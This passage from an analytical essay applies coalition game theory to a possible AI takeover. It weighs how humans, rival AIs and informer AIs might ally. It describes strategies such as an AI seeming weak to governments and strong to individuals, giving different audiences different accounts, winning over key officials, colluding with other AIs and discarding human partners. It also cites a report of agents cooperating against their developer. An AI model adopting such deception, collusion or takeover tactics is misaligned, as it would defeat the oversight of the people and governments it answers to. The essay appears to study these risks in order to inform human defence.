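The humans unite because the AI is the strongest bloc and would be the most dangerous partner, not out of loyalty to humanity. Some experiments with people support this logic. An economics working paper, *Too Big to Prevail*, considers groups that divide a prize only after they have formed, which lets members ask to renegotiate the original deal. It predicts that being "too strong" can hurt a player in this setting, and its experimental results support the prediction. In a laboratory test of self-enforcing coalitions, Jandoc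 and Juarez (2019) found that players learned to behave more strategically over time and moved closer to the theory's predictions for farsighted players.

Governments facing an AI might not be able to learn over time as laboratory players do. A player who makes a bad alliance loses a little money and tries again in the next round, but a government that makes a bad alliance with an AI may not get a second chance. The AI might be able to practise first by simulating the negotiations many times. The laboratory players were also all human, and people might find it harder, or easier, to turn on a human ally than on a machine.

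### An unstable human alliance

The result changes when the human blocs are more unequal. Suppose the AI has 42 points and the human blocs have 33, 14 and 11. The AI still needs only one ally and the humans still need all three blocs, so the Shapley values are the same as before. But the human alliance is no longer self-enforcing, because its strongest member has 33 points against the other two's combined 25 and would throw them out after defeating the AI. The two smaller blocs can foresee this, so they have no reason to join.

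The AI can't rule with the two smaller blocs either, because it outweighs them by 42 to 25. It can rule with the 33 bloc and either small bloc, because the two partners together outweigh it. It rules with the 33 and 11 blocs because that coalition is smaller, with 86 points rather than the 89 it would have with the 14 bloc. The 14 bloc loses everything because it is slightly stronger than the 11 bloc.

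This wouldn't immediately be an AI takeover, because the AI has 49% of the coalition's power and its two human partners could overrule it together. But if the AI's power grew by about 5% while theirs stayed the same, it would outweigh them and could throw them both out.

The strongest human bloc could prevent this by giving some of its power to the other two. If it gave three points to the bloc with 11 and two to the bloc with 14, the human shares would be 28, 16 and 14. No bloc would then outweigh the other two combined, and the three would rule without the AI. In practice, a leading country might let its allies build some of its weapons, or put its largest data centres under joint control. The allies would have to believe that it couldn't take them back. A leading country would probably find this hard to accept, because it would be giving up power to defeat a rival that it might hope to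 use.

### What the models leave out

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model takes each bloc's power as fixed. This matters a lot in the first example, where the three human blocs hold together while the AI has less power than their 60 points. An AI with 40 would have to grow by half before it could defeat them alone. People might have years to act, or only months if the AI could copy itself quickly. In the model, the humans unite immediately because they have no reason to wait. Real governments might delay, hoping that the AI would not grow more powerful or that another country would take on the burden.

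The blocs in the model also know how strong everyone is. If they didn't, the AI could profit by seeming weak. Suppose the human blocs have 25, 20 and 15 points and the AI has 40, but the others think it has 17. By the model's rule, the smallest safe coalition is then the AI with the 20- and 15-point blocs, and the 25-point bloc looks like the main threat. The coalition defeats that bloc, and the AI's partners then find that it has 40 points to their combined 35.

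People have misjudged their allies in this way before. From about 1922, as Lenin grew ill, the Soviet leaders Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin worked together against Trotsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev thought of Stalin mainly as an administrator, but by the end of 1927 he had driven both out of the Communist Party.

An AI may therefore do best to look strong to individuals and weak to governments. Looking strong attracts individuals who want to be on the winning side and whose own help won't change the result. Governments have to worry about what a partner could do to them later, so they find an AI that looks weak more reassuring. An AI might try to do both by telling each audience something different, but it would risk the two sharing what they were told.

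The model treats each human bloc as a unit, though people in governments and companies can defect separately. The AI might therefore gain more by winning over a few officials in key positions than by making a treaty with a bloc. With 40 points, it would not need any bloc as an ally if the individuals it won over together controlled just over 10 of the humans' 60 points.

The side with 60% of the world's power does not always win a war, especially if the other side strikes first. An AI that could disable its enemies' computers might win with 30%, and the war would then be over before the calculations of each side's power applied.

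### Would AIs act as one?

Suppose the AI's 40 points are instead split between two rival AIs, with 22 and 18, while the human blocs keep 25, 20 and 15. The coalition that rules is now the weaker AI with the two weaker human blocs. Together they have 53 points, none of them outweighs the other two combined, and every other trio has more power. The stronger AI and the strongest human bloc both lose, so this is not a contest between humans and AIs.

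So the disagreement between Karnofsky and Hanson depends mainly on whether AIs would act together. Kokotajlo has argued that they probably would. He thinks rival AIs might never exist, because the powerful ones could all be copies of one model or products of very similar training. Even AIs that wanted different things would probably be more like one another than like people, so the obvious alliance would be all the AIs against humanity. He points out that the European powers fought each other constantly but still divided Africa among themselves more or less peacefully.

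He also argues that a mixed alliance would not last. If the humans and most of the AIs combined to defeat one AI, the next target would likely be the humans, because their share of power would be shrinking. He expects that each group of AIs will at first win over human followers with false promises, then get rid of them once the AIs have settled their differences.

That prediction resembles the reasoning in the coalition model, in which members fear that their allies will turn on them next. But in the model this fear can protect a weak member. In a balanced trio of two AIs and one human bloc, the weaker AI would not help to throw out the humans, because it would then be alone with a stronger AI. The humans would be safe only while they had enough power to affect the balance, and that power would shrink as AIs needed them less.

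Kokotajlo's example of Africa also has exceptions. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, partly with weapons from other European countries. In Asia, Siam kept its independence while Britain and France were taking over its neighbours, partly because the two powers preferred to have a country between them. But Siam had to give up a lot of territory, and neither Ethiopia nor Siam survived simply by staying out of European politics.

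Kulveit thinks AIs would find it harder to cooperate than stories of AI takeover suggest. They would have to want to plot together, be willing to take the risk and be able to trust each other. He argues that most ways of building that trust would also help people monitor them. If AIs plotted by email, for example, an investigator could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If AIs could check each other's intentions by inspecting their code, their owners might be able to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that superintelligent AIs could understand such code but people couldn't. In that case, AIs could trust each other only after they had become too complicated for their owners to understand or for their owners' AIs to explain.

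Some AIs have already cooperated against their developer's wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated although the company meant to isolate them. It also reports that about 700 joined an attack on another company and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. This weakens the argument that AIs won't cooperate unless somebody designs them to. But all the agents came from one developer and shared an objective, so they are much better evidence about how similar AIs would behave than about whether two rival countries' AIs would join forces.

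If Kulveit is right about rivals and the METR report is a guide to similar systems, the number of AI developers could matter a lot. If one company's model ran most of the world's AI agents, the AIs would resemble the single bloc of 40, but if five companies in different countries each ran about a fifth and trained their models differently, the AIs would look more like rivals. Even then, the companies may train on much the same writing and copy one another's methods, which would make their AIs more alike than the companies themselves.

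### AIs that side with humans

AIs could also defect to the human side. If several AIs were planning a takeover, any one of them could report the others in return for a reward. A human network has the same weakness, since one informer may expose everyone. An AI informer could be much more useful than a human one, because it might know which other AIs were involved and how they communicated.

Humans have some advantages in making such a deal. They have courts and contracts, and a reputation for using them that they want to keep. A few officials or company executives could make the offer, since an AI doesn't need all of humanity to agree. The AIs in the plot, by contrast, are breaking the law and deceiving people together, which gives them little reason to trust one another. Revolutionaries have often turned on their allies. In 1794 Robespierre had Danton executed, and less than four months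 later Robespierre's own colleagues had him executed.

Whether an AI accepts a human offer would depend on how much it wants. Suppose that five AIs plan to divide the world equally, that the plot has a 60% chance of success, and that each AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will honour the agreement. An AI that simply wants as many resources as possible expects to get 0.6 × 0.7 × 20%, or 8.4% of the world. If it thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping their word, they would have to promise it more than 9% to win it over. Hardly any government would make such an offer, and a few officials couldn't make it believable.

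An AI with modest wants would accept a much smaller share of the world. Suppose that 1% of the world would give it 90% of the satisfaction it would get from owning everything. The plot then gives it at most 42% of that satisfaction on average, while a human promise of 1% gives it 81%. The first AI would reject the same promise, so it would help to know what a misaligned AI wants before bargaining with it. But an AI would have a reason to exaggerate its wants to get a better offer.

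Even an AI willing to inform on others would have to convince people that it was telling the truth. Investigators might easily check evidence that another AI had tried to copy its own weights, but it would be harder to show that a rival's design for a new security system contained a subtle weakness that would leave AIs in charge. AIs planning a takeover could choose plots that were difficult to explain. The AIs could also accuse one another, and officials who didn't understand the technical arguments might be unable to tell which accusation was honest.

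The AIs could make betrayal less attractive by arranging for each of them to keep some power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on the others' promises. One might control the chip factories and another the weapons. Humans could likewise try giving a cooperative AI property or legal rights that were hard to take away. They would need a government's support, and the AI might still doubt that the next government would respect the arrangement.

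Humans may fail to offer a deal in time. Companies might prefer to deny that their AIs were misaligned, and politicians might not want to explain to voters why they were paying a misaligned AI. People who expect AIs to make better use of opportunities for deals can point out that developers will keep making AIs more capable, while human institutions improve slowly. But humans need only one AI that knows about a plot to accept a deal, because the plot depends on all of them staying silent.

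An AI that helped humans defeat the other AIs would still be misaligned, and would be in a stronger position than before. Its human allies would have to keep it weaker than all of them combined, and make sure that none of them was tempted to use it against the rest.
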